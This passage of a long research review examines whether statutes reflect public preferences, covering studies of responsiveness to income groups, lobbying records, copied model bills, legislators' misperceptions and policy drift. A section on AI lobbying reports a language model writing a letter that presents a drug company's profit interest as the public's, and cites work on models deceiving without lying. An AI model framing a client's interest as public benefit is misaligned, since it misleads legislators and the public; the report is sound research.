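Elkjær and Klitgaard gathered 1,163 estimates of responsiveness to different income groups from 25 studies published up to 2020. In about two thirds of the comparisons between rich and poor, policy seemed to respond more to the rich, and in 12 per cent it seemed to respond more to the poor. Between the rich and the middle, policy seemed to respond more to the rich in about 60 per cent of comparisons and more to the middle in about 10 per cent. The rest showed roughly equal responsiveness or were ambiguous.

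In the most common result, which was also the most extreme, policy followed the rich and moved against the poor. This is surprising because rich and poor mostly want the same policies. Elkjær and Klitgaard traced the result to a choice of method. Its predicted probability was 8 per cent when researchers estimated responsiveness to each group separately, and 59 per cent when they put several groups into one equation, as Gilens and Page did.

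Researchers could defend the combined equation by saying that it measures influence, while separate equations measure only whether policy and preferences match. Elkjær and Klitgaard reasoned that, if so, the choice of method should matter less in Europe, where other research suggests that lower-income groups have more political influence than in the United States. They found that it mattered just as much in Europe, which makes it more likely, though not certain, that the extreme results are a statistical artifact.

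Studies of Germany and the Netherlands closely reproduced Gilens's findings, and a Swiss study of referendums found that only the rich had independent influence. Overall, research outside the United States found larger gaps in influence between rich and poor than research inside it. This is puzzling because the other countries studied generally have less inequality, stronger unions, higher turnout and less private money in politics. The gaps were also not reliably larger on economic policy, where the rich have the most to gain. Persson and Sundell, who counted how often policy matched each group's preferences instead of estimating influence, found only a slight edge for the rich.

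Money in politics can't easily explain a pattern that looks much the same with or without large campaign donations. Elkjær and Klitgaard think differences in political knowledge may partly explain it. People on higher incomes tend to know more about politics, so surveys measure their preferences with less error. When one equation includes several income groups, the group measured with the least error tends to look the most influential. Better-informed people also adjust their views more as circumstances change. Elkjær and Iversen found that, in 21 democracies, short-term changes in social spending followed the preferences of the rich, while the long-run level followed those of people on middle incomes. If that holds more widely, a corpus of accumulated law may represent people on middle incomes better than studies of recent changes suggest.

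Party also matters in the United States. Studies found that Republicans responded more to the rich than to the poor in about 80% of comparisons, and Democrats in about two-thirds. Democrats were more than twice as likely as Republicans to favour the poor. The governing party made almost no difference to how middle-income citizens fared against the rich.

The review is less conclusive than its number of estimates suggests. Many of the studies use similar methods, so they could share the same faults, and Elkjær and Klitgaard found signs that statistically significant results were more likely to be published. Enns's criticisms also apply to several of the studies, including the Dutch one. Still, few studies find that policy favours the poor over the rich, and researchers mostly disagree about whether the rich have a small advantage or an overwhelming one.

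### The very rich

None of this research measures the influence of the very rich. The 90th percentile of U.S. household income was about $155,000 in 2022. As Enns points out, two schoolteachers in Bakersfield, California, can earn that together. National surveys reach too few multimillionaires to support conclusions about them as a group.

Page and Gilens suspected that much of the influence they attributed to the affluent belonged to a tiny number of very wealthy people within that group. Their data could show this only if the views of the affluent were a good guide to those of the very rich. Enns checked this using a survey of wealthy people in the Chicago area whose median wealth was $7.5 million. Across 66 policy questions, the correlation between these respondents' views and the general public's was 0.67, well below the 0.94 between affluent and middle-income people.

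If the preferences of the affluent correlate with those of the middle at 0.94, and the preferences of the very rich correlate with those of the middle at 0.67, the correlation between the affluent and the very rich can be at most about 0.88. The affluent in Gilens's data must therefore be more similar to the middle than to the very rich. The exact limit is uncertain because the calculation combines surveys that asked different questions, one of which covers a single city.

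The very rich could still explain the advantage of proposals that the affluent like more than the poor do. If the very rich also tend to favor these proposals, and their money helps pass them, the data would look much as they do now, even if nobody in government paid special attention to a household earning $155,000. Surveys of ordinary respondents can't confirm this or rule it out, so records of lobbying and donations are the more direct evidence.

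## What lobbying records, copied bills and experiments show about influence

Since 1995, organisations that spend more than a small amount on lobbying Congress have had to report which bills they work on. Researchers can use these reports to see who lobbied on a bill and check whether they got what they wanted. The reports cover the organised interests that opinion surveys miss, but a group that gets its way might have got it without lobbying.

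### How often the richer side wins

Frank Baumgartner and four other political scientists tracked 98 issues in Washington from 1999 to 2002. They found the issues by asking a sample of lobbyists what they had most recently worked on, so the list includes many technical disputes that no pollster would ask about. According to the university magazine UNC Endeavors, the team interviewed more than 300 lobbyists and officials, studied 20,000 lobbying reports and gathered data on 2,221 major participants.

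*Lobbying and Policy Change* (2009) reports that 60 per cent of the lobbying campaigns it studied failed to change policy, and that resources explained less than 5 per cent of the difference between success and failure. The side that spent more on lobbying won about half the time, and so did the side that gave more in campaign contributions.

A campaign against a telephone tax shows how a well-funded and popular cause can fail. In 1999 telephone companies set out to abolish a 3 per cent federal tax, dating from the Spanish-American War, on phone bills. Nearly 100 groups, including consumer groups, joined them, and nobody organised against them. The House passed the repeal in May 2000 with only two votes against. Senate leaders put it off because they had other priorities. Supporters then tried to attach it to a spending bill, which the president vetoed for other reasons. By the next Congress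 the budget surplus had gone, and the repeal died in committee.

Money could still affect outcomes despite these findings. Groups tend to spend most where they expect a hard fight. If every extra $1 million raises a side's chance of winning by 10 percentage points, a company that starts with a 30 per cent chance can reach 50 per cent by outspending its opponents by $2 million. If all the big spenders are in that position, the richer side will win half the time even though its money made a large difference. Rich and poor groups also often work together, as they did on the phone tax, and then they win or lose together, so comparing winners with losers can't detect an advantage that a rich group shares with its poorer allies.

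The 98 issues also mostly concerned changes to laws that earlier lobbying had shaped. An industry that won a subsidy thirty years ago could lose half its battles today and still have the subsidy. This matters more to a value learner than the current win rate, because a legislative corpus also contains the results of the earlier battles. Other issues never come up. According to a review for the Cato Institute, Baumgartner's team found that money does at least get a group into the policy debate, and that the concerns of the poor were absent from the congressional agenda.

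### Stopping a bill before the vote

Baumgartner's team found that policy had not changed on about seven in ten issues after two years, and on six in ten after four, although far more of the competing sides wanted change than wanted to keep existing policy. Defenders of existing law have an easier job because they only need to raise doubts about an untried idea, while its supporters have to persuade busy leaders to make time for it. Defenders can also wait to act until a proposal looks likely to pass.

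Colorado, Nebraska and Wisconsin record the positions organisations take on each bill. Butler and Miller (2022) used these records in *Does Lobbying Affect Bill Advancement?* and found that lobbying predicted what happened to bills, especially lobbying against them. Lobbyists didn't win over members of the committees that handled the bills, but the lobbyists' positions strongly predicted which bills got onto the agenda.

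If lobbying works mainly at this stage, studies of floor votes, such as the Californian one, will miss most of its effect. Butler and Miller's result is a correlation, but it may understate how much opposition matters, because groups seldom lobby against bills that would fail anyway.

Spending figures from Rhode Island are suggestive but harder to interpret. According to The Providence Eye's *Rhode Island Environmentalists' Biggest Opponents at the State House Revealed*, opponents of environmental legislation outspent its supporters on lobbyists by more than six to one from 2018 to 2025. In one session, only one of the 20 bills that a leading climate group endorsed became law. Most bills fail in any legislature, though, so a fair test would compare these bills with similar ones that nobody lobbied against.

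### Lobbying positions on 42,000 bills

Groups' federal lobbying reports list the bills they lobbied on, but the groups don't have to disclose which side they took. Kim, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring Interest Group Positions on Legislation*, used GPT-4 to classify the descriptions in reports from 2009 to 2022 by whether the group supported the bill, opposed it, wanted to amend it or was only monitoring it. GPT-4's labels matched the researchers' on 97 per cent of 391 test descriptions, but these were the clear cases, which two of the researchers had independently labelled the same way.

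When a description was unclear, Kim and colleagues used a second model, trained on the network linking groups, bills, lobbyists and legislators. If two groups usually lobby the same way and one supports a bill, the other probably does too. Together the two models produced 279,104 positions by 12,032 groups on 42,475 bills.

The second model predicted about 70 per cent of these positions. Its inputs included each bill's final status, so its predictions aren't a fair test of whether lobbying affects what passes. Kim and colleagues avoided this problem in their analysis of outcomes by using only the positions that GPT-4 had read from the reports. For bills that became law, recorded support rose sharply around enactment and opposition barely changed. For bills the president vetoed, opposition and attempts to amend rose after floor passage. The timing is approximate because groups report only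 quarterly. The direction of cause is also unclear, since some groups may back a bill late because it is about to pass.

Across the whole dataset, groups supported bills about seven times as often as they opposed them. Support also outnumbered opposition in Hawaii, where the University of Hawaii's economic research organisation, UHERO, found that 63 per cent of the positions organisations took in the state's 2025 session were in support and 17 per cent in opposition. This doesn't contradict Butler and Miller, because most bills fail even when nobody opposes them. Opponents can therefore ignore bills until they start to move, while supporters have to work to get them moving.

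Tax bills attracted the largest share of support. Kim and colleagues say that such bills, including one on alcohol taxes, often benefit a well-defined group and harm nobody. But if brewers pay less tax, other people must pay more or the government must spend less. As Olson's theory predicts, nobody hires a lobbyist over such small, scattered costs. A lack of recorded opposition is therefore poor evidence that the public approves.

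These datasets may eventually settle some old disagreements. Hall, Basseches and colleagues (2024) compiled more than 13 million positions from 17 state legislatures in *CHORUS*, partly because studies of influence keep contradicting each other. For example, Gilens and Page's results for business groups are hard to reconcile with those of Baumgartner's team, and other researchers found that interest groups explain little of the gap between state policy and majority opinion.

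### Bills that interest groups write

Interest groups also draft bills and give them to legislators to introduce. In California, bills sponsored by interest groups become law more often than other bills. This could mean that the groups draft better bills, or that their backing deters opponents. *Interest Group Influence on Policy Proposals and Passage* (Bos 2025) offers another explanation. In its mathematical model, a group that proposes a bill also has to pay for the fight to pass it, so it proposes only when it expects weak opposition. Legislators don't pay for this, so they also introduce bills that face strong opposition. Bills from groups would then pass more often because the groups had chosen easier fights.

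If Bos is right, statutes will include a disproportionate number of provisions that an organised group wanted and no other organised group cared enough to stop. Some of these will be popular, but others, like the sugar quota, will not.

A model bill is a template that an organisation writes for use in many states. To find copies, researchers use software that first breaks bills into short overlapping sequences of, for example, five words. Suppose a model bill contains the clause "A plaintiff shall file all available asbestos trust claims before trial", and a state bill reads "A plaintiff must file all available asbestos trust claims before the trial begins". Three of the seven five-word sequences in the model clause also appear in the state bill, which is enough to flag the pair for a closer look. The software therefore doesn't have to compare every bill in full with every other.

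The software then lines up the two passages word by word and scores them. If each matching word earns two points and each changed or inserted word loses one, the ten matches earn 20 points. The change from "shall" to "must" and the inserted "the" reduce the score to 18. An exact copy would score 22. Researchers count a passage as copied if it scores above a threshold they choose, and they exclude phrases that appear in nearly every bill, such as the one that sets its effective date.

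Burgess, Giraudy and colleagues (2016) built a program, the Legislative Influence Detector, that found 14,137 instances of text shared between model legislation and state bills, and 45,405 instances shared between one bill and another. Much of the copying is evidently between legislators. *Capturing Business Power Across the States with Text Reuse* compares nearly 1,000 leaked proposals from a leading business lobbying group with the legislation that states introduced or enacted between 1995 and 2013.

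The most widely reported count comes from a 2019 investigation by USA Today, The Arizona Republic and the Center for Public Integrity. The two newspapers compared known model bills with nearly a million bills from Congress and all fifty states. Over eight years, legislators introduced at least 10,000 bills that were almost entirely copied, and more than 2,100 of them became law. More than 4,000 of the copied bills benefited industry. Copies made up about 1 per cent of the bills examined, but this is a minimum because the newspapers could find only near-verbatim copies of models they already had. In a separate analysis, the Center found tens of thousands of bills with identical phrases. The National Press Foundation's *Tracking Copycat Bills* describes a tracker the Center's reporters built, which lets users check whether wording from one state's bill has appeared in others.

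Legislators often don't know where their bills come from. The reporters interviewed more than 50 sponsors of copied bills. Half knew they had sponsored model legislation, but 20 did not know the source or claimed to have written at least part of the bill. Thomas Murt of Pennsylvania had put his name to 72 copied bills, more than any other legislator, after reading short memos that didn't list the bills' authors. When the reporters explained two of the bills to him, he said he would reconsider his support.

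The titles can mislead too. The Asbestos Transparency Act requires people with mesothelioma, a cancer caused by asbestos, to seek money from a compensation trust before they can sue a company. That can take months, and many patients die within a year of diagnosis. The act does not require companies to reveal which products contain asbestos. Legislators introduced the bill in at least 32 states and passed it in 12.

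### Why a copied law may still be popular

Shared text shows where a law's wording came from, but the public may like a law that an interest group wrote. The copied bills found by the investigation included ones that made sex offenders register with the police, helped members of the military vote and increased penalties for human trafficking. Murt was the main sponsor of only one copied bill, which a liberal group wrote and which would have banned smoking in workplaces. Many state legislators have few staff, so they may copy a good bill just to save the work of drafting one.

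The "Right to Try" laws, which let terminally ill patients try experimental drugs, are a more ambiguous case. The Goldwater Institute, a conservative think tank, promoted the model bill after a chain of cancer hospitals approached it, and the institute and the hospital chain paid for focus groups to test the name. The bill passed in 41 states and then in Congress, with votes from both parties. People may well have liked the idea, even though a federal programme already approved more than 90 per cent of requests for such drugs. A value learner could reasonably infer from these laws that the public sympathises with dying patients, but not that it had carefully considered how drugs should be regulated.

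Researchers need a poll or a vote to show that the public opposes a copied law, and Arizona held a vote on one. Its legislature created school vouchers for children with disabilities in 2011, using language from several advocacy groups, and later extended them to all pupils. In 2018 voters rejected universal vouchers by 65 to 35 per cent. The legislature passed them again in 2022, and opponents failed to collect enough signatures to force another vote.

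Copying makes it harder to count laws as evidence. Twelve states have the same asbestos law because one organisation wrote the text and took it to all of them, so they did not reach the same conclusion separately. Each legislature still had to pass it, so the twelve laws are stronger evidence than one law, but much weaker than twelve independent ones.

Text matching also misses the influence of lobbyists who change a bill instead of writing it. The Scholars Strategy Network's *How Do Lobbyists Influence Bills in State Legislatures?* describes a strategy in which lobbyists offer a legislator money or information in return for changes to a bill their client dislikes. It studies how industry used this strategy on electronic waste bills. If a popular recycling bill passed with terms that manufacturers chose, researchers who compared polls with outcomes would count it as a success for the public.

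### Access and persuasion

Joshua Kalla and David Broockman (2016) tested whether donors get better access to Congress. A political organisation asked 191 congressional offices for meetings with some of its local members, all of whom had given money to campaigns. It told a randomly chosen group of offices that these people were donors and did not mention donations to the other offices. Senior policymakers made themselves available three to four times more often when they knew the attendees were donors.

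The researchers randomised what the offices knew, so nothing else can easily explain the difference. But they measured who attended the meetings, and a meeting may not change a vote. Many lobbyists mainly meet with legislators who already agree with them, and they help those legislators with research and drafting. In those cases, access affects how hard a legislator works on a bill more than which side they take.

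*The Limits of Lobbying* (Camp, Schwam-Baird and Zelizer, 2023) reports four experiments that tested persuasion directly, using real lobbyists. In a southern state, a disabled veteran who lobbied on veterans' issues briefed randomly assigned legislators in person about some of 16 bills. A legislative staffer gave other legislators the same information. The experiment measured whether legislators cosponsored the bills. The other three experiments were in a northern state, where lobbyists for colleges sent legislators information about education funding and asked them to tweet their support.

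| Legislators who publicly supported the measure | Control group | Contacted by lobbyist | Briefed by staffer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Southern state, veterans' bills, 2016 | 16.3% | 13.5% | 26.7% |
| Northern state, education, 2016 | 2.9% | 1.4% | – |
| Northern state, education, 2017 | 3.4% | 2.4% | – |
| Northern state, education, 2018 | 0% | 0% | – |

The lobbyists had no detectable effect in any of the experiments. The staffer did, although the estimated effect fell from about ten percentage points to four after Camp and colleagues adjusted for which bills each group happened to hear about. Legislators can apparently learn from a briefing, but are wary when the person giving it has an interest in the result.

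The results from the northern state are weak evidence either way. The percentages imply only 13 expressions of support in the control groups and eight among the legislators who received the lobbyists' material. The lobbyists represented veterans and colleges and offered information but no campaign money, so they are not the kind people usually worry about. The experiments also began after the bills had been drafted, so they could not detect influence over the drafting.

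Camp and colleagues mention two other experiments. Yan (2020) found that a phone call from an interest group's staff did not make state legislators more likely to support its bill, though calls from constituents may have. Grose and colleagues (2022) found that lobbying a legislator's staff raised the legislator's public support for an education measure by 12 points, but only when the lobbyist took the staffer out to dinner. If that holds up, personal relationships matter more than arguments and are much harder to find in public records.

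### What legislators think the public wants

Legislators who want to follow the public can still get its views wrong. Before a special session in 2008, Daniel Butler and David Nickerson surveyed 10,690 people in New Mexico about the governor's spending proposals. They sent a randomly chosen half of the state's legislators the results for their own districts. These legislators were much more likely than the rest to vote in line with their constituents.

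So at least some legislators in New Mexico had been voting against their constituents' views without realising it. Similar mistakes may explain some of the cases in which Matsusaka found legislators voting with their ideology when their districts disagreed. But the New Mexico evidence comes from one session in one state, and most legislators would have had no other polling on the spending proposals involved.

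Broockman and Christopher Skovron (2018) measured how large such mistakes are. In 2012 and 2014 they asked 3,765 state legislators and state legislative candidates to estimate their constituents' support for policies on nine issues, including gun control, and compared the answers with survey-based estimates of opinion in each district. Politicians of both parties thought their constituents were considerably more conservative than the surveys indicated, and Republicans were further off than Democrats. One likely reason is that politicians judge opinion partly by who contacts them, and in those years Republican voters were especially likely to get in touch.

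Pilet, Sheffer and colleagues interviewed 866 politicians in Belgium, Canada, Germany and Switzerland, and found that most of them also overestimated how conservative voters were. These countries have very different parties and electoral systems, so American campaign finance or primaries can't be the whole explanation.

Lobbying may contribute to the mistakes. Hertel-Fernandez, Mildenberger and Stokes (2019) surveyed senior staff in the US Congress, who also misjudged constituents' opinions and tended to think that constituents agreed with them. Staff who relied more on conservative and business groups for information misjudged opinion more. This correlation doesn't establish that the groups caused the errors, because staff may choose groups that share their assumptions.

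Legislators evidently aren't very good judges of public opinion, although Nay and McAdams both expect the fear of losing office to make them good ones. Legislators also mostly err in the same direction, so combining many statutes won't remove the error.

The surveys might overstate politicians' mistakes, however. Americans overwhelmingly tell pollsters that they support background checks for gun buyers, yet in 2016 Maine voters narrowly rejected a measure to extend the checks to most private sales. A politician who expected that result would have looked badly misinformed when judged against a poll. The campaign and turnout may explain part of the difference, as in other referendums, so neither the polls nor the vote is simply the correct measure of public opinion.

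Giving politicians better information is harder than the New Mexico experiment suggests. Kalla and Ethan Porter (2021) invited 2,346 American legislators to use a website that showed opinion in their districts. Despite repeated reminders, only 11 per cent opened it, and those who did were no more accurate about their constituents' views afterwards. In New Mexico, Butler and Nickerson had sent legislators figures on proposals they were about to vote on, whereas Kalla and Porter offered general information that legislators had to look up, on prominent issues where many had probably already decided what voters thought.

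### Lobbying with AI

Nay, who wants AI systems to learn values from law, also ran an early test of AI as a lobbyist, described in *Large Language Models as Corporate Lobbyists* (2023). He gave OpenAI's text-davinci-003, a model from late 2022, summaries of congressional bills and companies' descriptions of their businesses. The model had to judge whether each bill was relevant to the company, and it was right in 75.1 per cent of 485 cases. Always answering "no" would have been right in 70.9 per cent, or about 20 fewer cases. The previous model scored 52.2 per cent.

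*Language Models can Subtly Deceive Without Lying* (2024) notes that the test set was small and introduces a larger one with 4,439 pairs of bills and companies. The model is also long out of date, so its score is mainly of historical interest.

The letters the model wrote remain more relevant, because they show that even this early model could present a company's interest as the public's when told to. Nay asked for a letter on behalf of a drug company about a bill to let Medicare negotiate drug prices, and the model wrote in favour of the bill. Nay then told it to seek changes that would increase the company's profits while giving broader reasons for them. In the new letter, the model still praised the bill but asked that negotiators take the cost of research and marketing into account so that prices would be "fair and reasonable".

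The second model that Kim and colleagues built in 2025 uses networks to predict whether a group will support a bill, oppose it or do neither, and it was right 79 per cent of the time. A lobbyist could use such predictions to learn, before drafting a proposal, who is likely to resist it. In Bos's model, groups need this information when they decide which bills to propose.

AI has already written law. In 2023 the city council of Porto Alegre in Brazil passed an ordinance on stolen water meters that ChatGPT had drafted at a council member's request. He submitted the text unchanged and didn't tell his colleagues where it came from until it had passed. In April 2025 the United Arab Emirates announced plans to use AI to help write new laws and review existing ones. Its laws would not have the democratic standing that Nay relies on, but elected legislatures could adopt the same methods.

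Nay worries about developers training later models on such laws. Suppose a model learns from statutes, a lobbyist or legislator uses it to draft a bill, and the bill passes. The next model would then learn from the new statute as if it were evidence of what people want, although some of its content came from the earlier model's assumptions. Nay argues that if AI influences law in ways that don't follow from human intentions, it could corrupt the only democratically legitimate source of values for AI. Many small suggestions that nobody examined closely could be enough to cause this, even if the AI had no goals of its own.

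A legislature still has to pass the bill, but the record on copied bills suggests this is a limited safeguard. State legislators sponsored thousands of bills written by outsiders, sometimes unknowingly, well before language models could draft a statute. Nay expects AI lobbying to attract less notice and have more effect in state and local government than in Congress. Cheaper lobbying could also help charities and ordinary citizens, who can't spend as much as companies. Nay grants, however, that campaign donations arguably matter more than anything a model can write.

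Letters that seem to come from constituents could do more harm than letters from lobbyists, which the legislators in Camp and colleagues' experiments largely ignored. Legislators already misjudge public opinion partly because of who writes to them, and AI lets one organisation send thousands of different messages in the names of ordinary voters. A legislator who sincerely tried to follow public opinion could then act on the views of whoever paid for the messages instead.

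## How laws change when opinion changes, and how long old laws last

Most of the evidence so far concerns bills that legislatures were considering when people gave their views in polls or votes. But a legislative corpus consists mainly of laws that earlier legislatures passed, some before anyone now alive was born. A value learner therefore also depends on how quickly legislators revise laws when opinion changes, and on what happens to the laws they never revise.

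### New laws and the law in force

Governments publish statutes in two forms. Session laws are the acts a legislature passed in a particular year, in their original wording. A code collects the provisions still in force, arranged by subject, with later amendments written into the text. A developer who trains a model on a code is using the work of many successive legislatures, and the latest one contributed little of it. In the Niskanen Center's *Can state politicians be held accountable to the public?* (2023), the political scientist Christopher Warshaw says that only an "extremely small percentage" of laws change in any two-year period, and that a typical state legislature makes one to three major policy changes a year.

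If a legislature revises a fixed share *r* of its provisions each year, chosen at random, the share still unrevised after *t* years is (1 − *r*)ᵗ.

| Revised each year | Untouched after 10 years | After 30 years | After 50 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 90% | 74% | 61% |
| 2% | 82% | 55% | 36% |
| 5% | 60% | 21% | 8% |

Real legislatures revise laws on taxes and benefits often and leave other subjects alone for generations. If a legislature revises a fifth of its provisions at 8 per cent a year and the rest at 0.5 per cent, the average rate is 2 per cent, but 63 per cent of the original text survives for 50 years. If every provision had the same 2 per cent chance of being revised each year, 36 per cent would survive.

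An old law is a misleading record of public preferences when opinion has changed and the law has not. Age alone doesn't make a law misleading, since legislators leave some old laws, such as the ban on murder, in place because nearly everyone wants them.

### Opinion moves, then policy

Benjamin Page and Robert Shapiro published an early large study of how policy changes with public opinion in 1983. They searched American polls from 1935 to 1979 for repeated questions and found 357 cases in which opinion had changed significantly. In about a third of these, policy stayed the same. Where policy did change, it moved in the same direction as opinion about two thirds of the time, and more often when the shift in opinion was large. Chance alone would give about half, so opinion and policy were linked, but only loosely.

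In *The Macro Polity* (2002), Robert Erikson, Michael MacKuen and James Stimson studied the general direction of opinion and policy instead of separate issues. They combined many repeated survey questions into an index of how liberal the public was, which they called its mood. They measured policy as a running total of major laws, adding liberal laws and subtracting conservative ones. When the public's mood became more liberal, more liberal laws followed, partly because voters elected different politicians and partly because sitting politicians adjusted to the change.

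As liberal laws accumulated, the public's mood became more conservative again. The Monkey Cage's *The Public Is a Thermostat* (2010) compares this to a thermostat: people find government "too hot" after it expands and "too cold" after it shrinks. The indices of policy and opinion have no common unit, so they can show that the two move together but not whether policy is where people want it.

### The thermostatic model

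Wlezien (1995), in *The Public as Thermostat*, developed the idea for government spending. The starting point is that people find it hard to say how much a government should spend on defence, but can say whether they want more or less than it spends now. This *relative preference* is the gap between the level they want and the level they have. Soroka and Wlezien (2004), in *Degrees of democracy*, used one equation for the public and another for policymakers:

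Rₜ = a + β₁Pₜ + β₂Wₜ + eₜ

ΔPₜ = ρ + β₃Rₜ₋₁ + β₄Zₜ₋₁ + μₜ

In the first equation, the public's relative preference in a given year (R) depends on current policy (P) and on the level people would like. Surveys rarely measure that level, so W stands for researchers' approximation of it. If the public behaves like a thermostat, β₁ is negative, because people ask for a smaller increase once they have got part of the one they wanted. In the second equation, the change in policy (ΔP) depends on the previous year's relative preference and on other influences (Z), such as which party governs. If policy responds to the public, β₃ is positive. In both equations, a and ρ are constants, and e and μ are errors. Opinion enters with a year's delay because legislators settle most of a budget the year before it takes effect.

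Suppose people want the government to spend $100 billion on health and it spends $80 billion, a gap of $20 billion. If legislators close a quarter of the remaining gap each year, spending rises to $85 billion, then $88.75 billion, then about $91.6 billion. After three years the gap has fallen to about $8.4 billion. A pollster would find much less demand for extra spending, even though people still want the government to spend $100 billion.

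If support for more health spending falls after a health act passes, people may be satisfied with the act, but anyone checking statutes against polls could easily mistake the drop for regret. If the government spent exactly what the public wanted, polls would show no demand for an increase.

Wlezien tested the first equation on American surveys from 1973 to 1991, which asked whether the government was spending too much, too little or about the right amount. He used dislike of the Soviet Union as a proxy for how much defence spending people wanted. When Congress appropriated more, net support for further increases fell for defence and across a set of five social programmes. Soroka and Wlezien extended the model to Britain and Canada and found that the strength of both links varied by country and by type of spending. They also warn that β₃ could be positive because the public and politicians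 are reacting to the same events.

Budgets are a favourable test, however, because legislators have to reconsider them every year, while most other statutes stay in force until someone changes them.

Public support for a law can also grow after it passes. Devin Caughey, Warshaw's co-author, gives the example of Social Security in MIT News' *Giving the people what they want?* The programme was fairly popular when Congress created it in the 1930s and became very popular once people were receiving it. A value learner that took the original act as a sign of strong public support would be right about later generations but would overstate support among the people who first lived under it.

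### Eight decades of state policy

In *Policy Preferences and Policy Change* (2018), Caughey and Warshaw studied the American states from 1936 to 2014. When a state's public became more liberal, its policies later did too, on economic issues and especially on social ones. The effect in any one year was small, but it added up to large changes over many years. Their book *Dynamic Democracy* (2022) also compares policy with majority opinion in 72 issue areas and finds that they matched roughly 60 per cent of the time, almost the same as Matsusaka's figure for ten issues. Steven Rogers, another political scientist the Niskanen Center interviewed, puts the book's figure at 59 per cent, rising by about 3 per cent a decade. If he means percentage points, getting from 59 to 80 per cent would take seventy years.

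Medicaid, the public health insurance programme for people on low incomes, shows how laws can change with public opinion. The Affordable Care Act expanded it, but many states declined to take part at first. More joined as the expansion became popular. Virginia's Republicans, who lost seats in 2017 but kept control of the legislature, accepted it soon afterwards. Caughey and Warshaw found that changes in party control explain only a fraction of policy's responsiveness to opinion, which means that much of it must come from politicians already in office.

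This is hard to reconcile with Matsusaka's study of referendums, in which legislators mostly followed their own ideology and barely reacted to close races. Rogers also doubts that legislators have much to fear from voters. Only about 11 per cent of voters can name their state representative, and from 2001 to 2020 about 35 per cent of legislators in single-member districts had no opponent in either the primary or the general election. But Matsusaka studied votes on particular contested laws, while Caughey and Warshaw measured the overall direction of policy over decades. Legislators could follow their state's general outlook and still vote against public opinion on particular issues, such as charter schools or wolves.

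In the 1930s, almost no Black southerners could vote. Caughey argues that southern members of Congress did respond to the opinions of white southerners in those years. A statute from that period could therefore reflect what voters wanted without reflecting what much of the public wanted.

### Keeping pace from behind

Policy can move with every change in public opinion and still always fall short of what people want. Simonovits, Guess and Nagler (2019), in *Responsiveness without Representation*, showed this with state minimum wages, where both law and preference can be measured in dollars. According to the Concord Monitor, their survey told people their state's minimum wage and asked what it should be. States where people wanted a higher minimum tended to have one. Yet in all fifty states the legal minimum was below what residents wanted, by about $2 an hour on average. The shortfall was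 $2.56 in states without direct democracy and 90 cents smaller in states with it.

In Enns's equation, this is a positive slope with a constant that is too low. The size of the gap is less certain. Hearing the current figure may have pulled people's answers towards it, which would make the true gap larger than the measured one. But people can also name a generous wage in a survey without weighing any effect on prices or jobs, which could make the true gap smaller.

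Simonovits and Bor (2023), in *Stability and change in the opinion–policy relationship*, repeated the comparison for 2014, 2016, 2019 and 2021. People came to want considerably higher minimum wages, and the average minimum rose about as fast, so the average gap stayed much the same. But the gap widened in many states, while in others the minimum rose faster than preferences and closed it. If a developer had corrected for the bias in 2014 by adding $2 to every state's minimum, the same correction in 2021 would have been too small in some states and too large in others. The direction of the error can also depend on which government sets the wage. Simonovits and Payson (2023), in *Locally Controlled Minimum Wages Leapfrog Public Preferences*, found that local governments set minimums higher than residents want.

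### When the words stay the same and the effect changes

A gap of this kind can open without anyone voting for it. *Policy drift* occurs when the text of a law stays the same but its effect changes because circumstances do. The federal minimum wage has been $7.25 an hour since 2009, and 20 states have kept to that figure throughout, as Dube, in *A Minimum Wage Natural Experiment Has Been Running for Over a Decade*, points out. If prices rise by an assumed 2.5 per cent a year, the wage is worth 7.25 ÷ 1.025ᵗ in 2009 dollars after *t* years:

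| Years since 2009 | Wage in the statute | Value in 2009 dollars | Wage needed to keep its 2009 value |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | $7.25 | $7.25 | $7.25 |
| 5 | $7.25 | $6.41 | $8.20 |
| 10 | $7.25 | $5.66 | $9.28 |
| 17 | $7.25 | $4.76 | $11.03 |

On this assumption, the minimum wage had lost about a third of its value by 2026. A bill to cut it by a third would have had to pass both chambers and get past the president. Inflation had the same effect without a bill, so employers who wanted a lower minimum only had to stop Congress from raising it. The power to block bills usually protects existing policy, but here it preserved the dollar amount in the law while the wage's real value fell.

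The public doesn't seem to have wanted inflation to erode the minimum wage. *Tying the minimum wage to inflation is favored by nearly two-thirds*, a survey of 2,700 registered voters by the University of Maryland's Program for Public Consultation, also found that majorities of both parties favoured a $12 minimum. Respondents first received background information, including how inflation had changed the minimum's value.

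Drift can also extend a law's reach. In 1983 Congress decided to tax the Social Security benefits of single people with incomes above $25,000. It never indexed the threshold to inflation, so a tax aimed at better-off pensioners now falls on many with modest incomes. A model trained on the current code would be given the same $25,000 figure, which doesn't show whom Congress meant to tax.

### Laws that nobody enforces

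New York made adultery a crime in 1907 and repealed the law only in 2024, though prosecutors had hardly ever used it for decades. Legislators have little to gain from repealing such laws. Repeal takes time they could spend on something voters care about, and an opponent could describe a vote for repeal as a vote for adultery. The law still partly reflected public opinion, since most Americans think adultery is wrong. But an AI that learned values from it would also have wrongly concluded that they wanted adultery punished.

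Courts add to the number of dead laws. When judges rule that a statute is unconstitutional, officials can no longer enforce it, but the text stays in the code until the legislature removes it. The US Supreme Court struck down Texas's ban on gay sex in 2003, and the ban was still in the state's penal code twenty years later. A legislative corpus excludes court opinions, so the ruling would be missing from it. Some published codes include editor's notes about such rulings, but a developer could easily strip out the notes when cleaning the data.

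An unenforced law can also become enforceable again. In April 2024 Arizona's supreme court ruled that prosecutors could enforce an abortion ban from 1864, which had been dormant for about fifty years. The legislature repealed it within weeks, and that November more than 60 per cent of voters chose to add a right to abortion to the state constitution. While the ban was dormant, its presence in the code was almost no evidence of what Arizonans wanted.

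### What dates and records could recover

If each provision had a date, a value learner could treat it as evidence about the public at the time it was passed. On Ansolabehere and Kuriwaki's figures, a bill's passage raises the estimated chance that a majority supports it from an initial 50 per cent to 62 per cent. If there is a one in five chance that the majority has changed sides since, the estimate for today is 0.62 × 0.8 + 0.38 × 0.2, or 57 per cent. Dates would also help the learner find sums of money that inflation has eroded. But the date of the last amendment can mislead, because legislatures often renumber sections or correct cross-references without reconsidering what a law does.

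Repeal histories would restore the laws that a current code leaves out. If a legislature passed a law in 1950 and repealed it in 1990, for example, that history suggests which way opinion moved. Records of failed repeal attempts also help distinguish laws that legislators fought over and kept from laws that everyone forgot. The best evidence that an old law still has support may be a vote to renew it when it is due to expire, although a renewal goes through the same committees and lobbies as any other bill.

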